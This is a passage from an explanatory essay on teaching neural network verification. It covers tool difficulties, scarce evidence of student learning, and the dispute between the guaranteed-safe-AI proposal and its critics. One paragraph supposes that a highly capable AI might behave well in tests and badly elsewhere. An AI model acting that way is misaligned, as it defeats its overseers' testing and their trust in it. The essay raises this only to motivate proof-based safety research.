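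The Munich rule excludes students who have taken only one of the two courses, while an open course has to teach more of the basics or some students will struggle to keep up. Luxembourg's project requires C++ and CUDA, a system for programming graphics processors, and some of NNV's examples need a MATLAB licence.

In 2019 the tools were a bigger obstacle. Komendantskaya tried to verify the perceptron in three languages, as a good student might. When she used Python with a solver called Z3, the solver had no access to the network itself, so she had to generate a finite set of test inputs and prove on paper that they covered the input region. Coq, a program for writing mathematical proofs, let her define the network exactly, but when she tried to compute a single output in Coq, she got a very long unevaluated expression. F* could prove the claim about the region but had trouble with the network's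 output at a single point.

She concluded that students and companies wanted to learn verification, but that no tools were mature and easy enough for mass teaching. Even individual master's projects with top students were difficult.

That conclusion is no longer true of the tools. Komendantskaya herself has since co-written a course text with exercises, *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and Komendantskaya). The first example by Li and colleagues defines a network and computes its bounds in about 50 lines of Python. Students still need both subjects, even with easier tools, because they can run those 50 lines without knowing why the bounds are sound or what a loose bound means.

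### Evidence that students learn these skills

No published study appears to measure what students learn from a course on neural network verification. The available evidence is grading rules, student projects and teachers' reports such as Komendantskaya's. A finished project shows what a team could produce with help, a template and several weeks. The projects students publish are also probably better than average.

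The closest research is on other formal methods. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how learners and researchers understand linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one round of think-aloud interviews. Participants translated between English and formulas in both directions, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when translating English into formulas.

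This result suggests that students should practise writing specifications more than reading them. It may not fully apply to neural networks, because most of their specifications contain no temporal operators. Students have to choose numbers and input ranges instead, and a study of temporal logic does not measure how well they do that.

Working code is also becoming weaker evidence of understanding, because a programming agent like the one that helped build the competition tool Vibecheck could write much of a course project. Beckert and colleagues allow students to use generative AI for tasks such as polishing text or finding ideas, but hold them responsible for the result. The University of Illinois's fall 2025 course has a stricter rule: students who cannot show sufficient knowledge get zero for the whole homework.

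A small study could measure what students gain. Before and after the course, researchers could give students a network, a specification and a verifier's answer, and ask which conclusions follow. Some answers would be "unknown", and some specifications would omit an important case. Comparing them with students who had studied only adversarial attacks would show whether the gain came from learning verification.

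### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers expect proofs to become central to the safety of advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, and people can check this proof. The proof may guarantee a limit on the probability of harm rather than perfect safety.

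The case for formal verification is strongest for systems more capable than the people testing them, because such a system might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. A powerful AI could write a controller together with a proof that it meets its specification. A simple program can check the proof, so people would not have to trust the AI or understand how it found either. They would still have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model. This approach also partly avoids the problem of scale, because the proof could cover a small program written by a language model instead of the language model itself. Half the topics in the Karlsruhe seminar concern this direction, such as using language models to write proofs and specifications.

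Critics reply that the specification and the world model are the hard parts, and that nobody has them for the dangers people worry about most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model describes it accurately. For example, proving that an AI system will never help cause a disease would require a model of the human body that biology cannot supply.

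A simpler example is a car travelling at 20 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it stops within 25 metres, and a verifier can prove that it always stops within 30. On a wet road the brakes may slow it by only 4 metres per second every second, and it then needs 50 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but its world model describes a dry road. Proponents can answer that a careful engineer would include a range of road conditions in the model. That works for brakes because engineers know what to measure. It is much harder for a system that talks to millions of people, because nobody can list the relevant conditions.

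The critics' point also applies to much smaller systems. Slides from École Polytechnique include the question of how anyone could specify mathematically that a network must recognise a stop sign. If that is already too hard, specifying "harm" is a very long way off. But this argument does not rule out narrower uses, such as proving that a program never sends data to an unapproved address.

If proponents are right, students should learn to write specifications, model physical systems and use proof assistants, perhaps starting with the Vehicle tutorial and its chapter on Agda. If critics are right, students who want to work on the safety of language models need only the few weeks that ETH Zurich gives to certification, and should spend the rest of their time on evaluation, monitoring and interpretability. Neither position supports spending months on relaxations for ReLU networks.

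The dispute matters much less for students who want to work on aircraft, robots or power systems, because their networks are often small and they can state many of their requirements in numbers. A full course followed by the tutorial by Li and colleagues would be a sensible use of their time.
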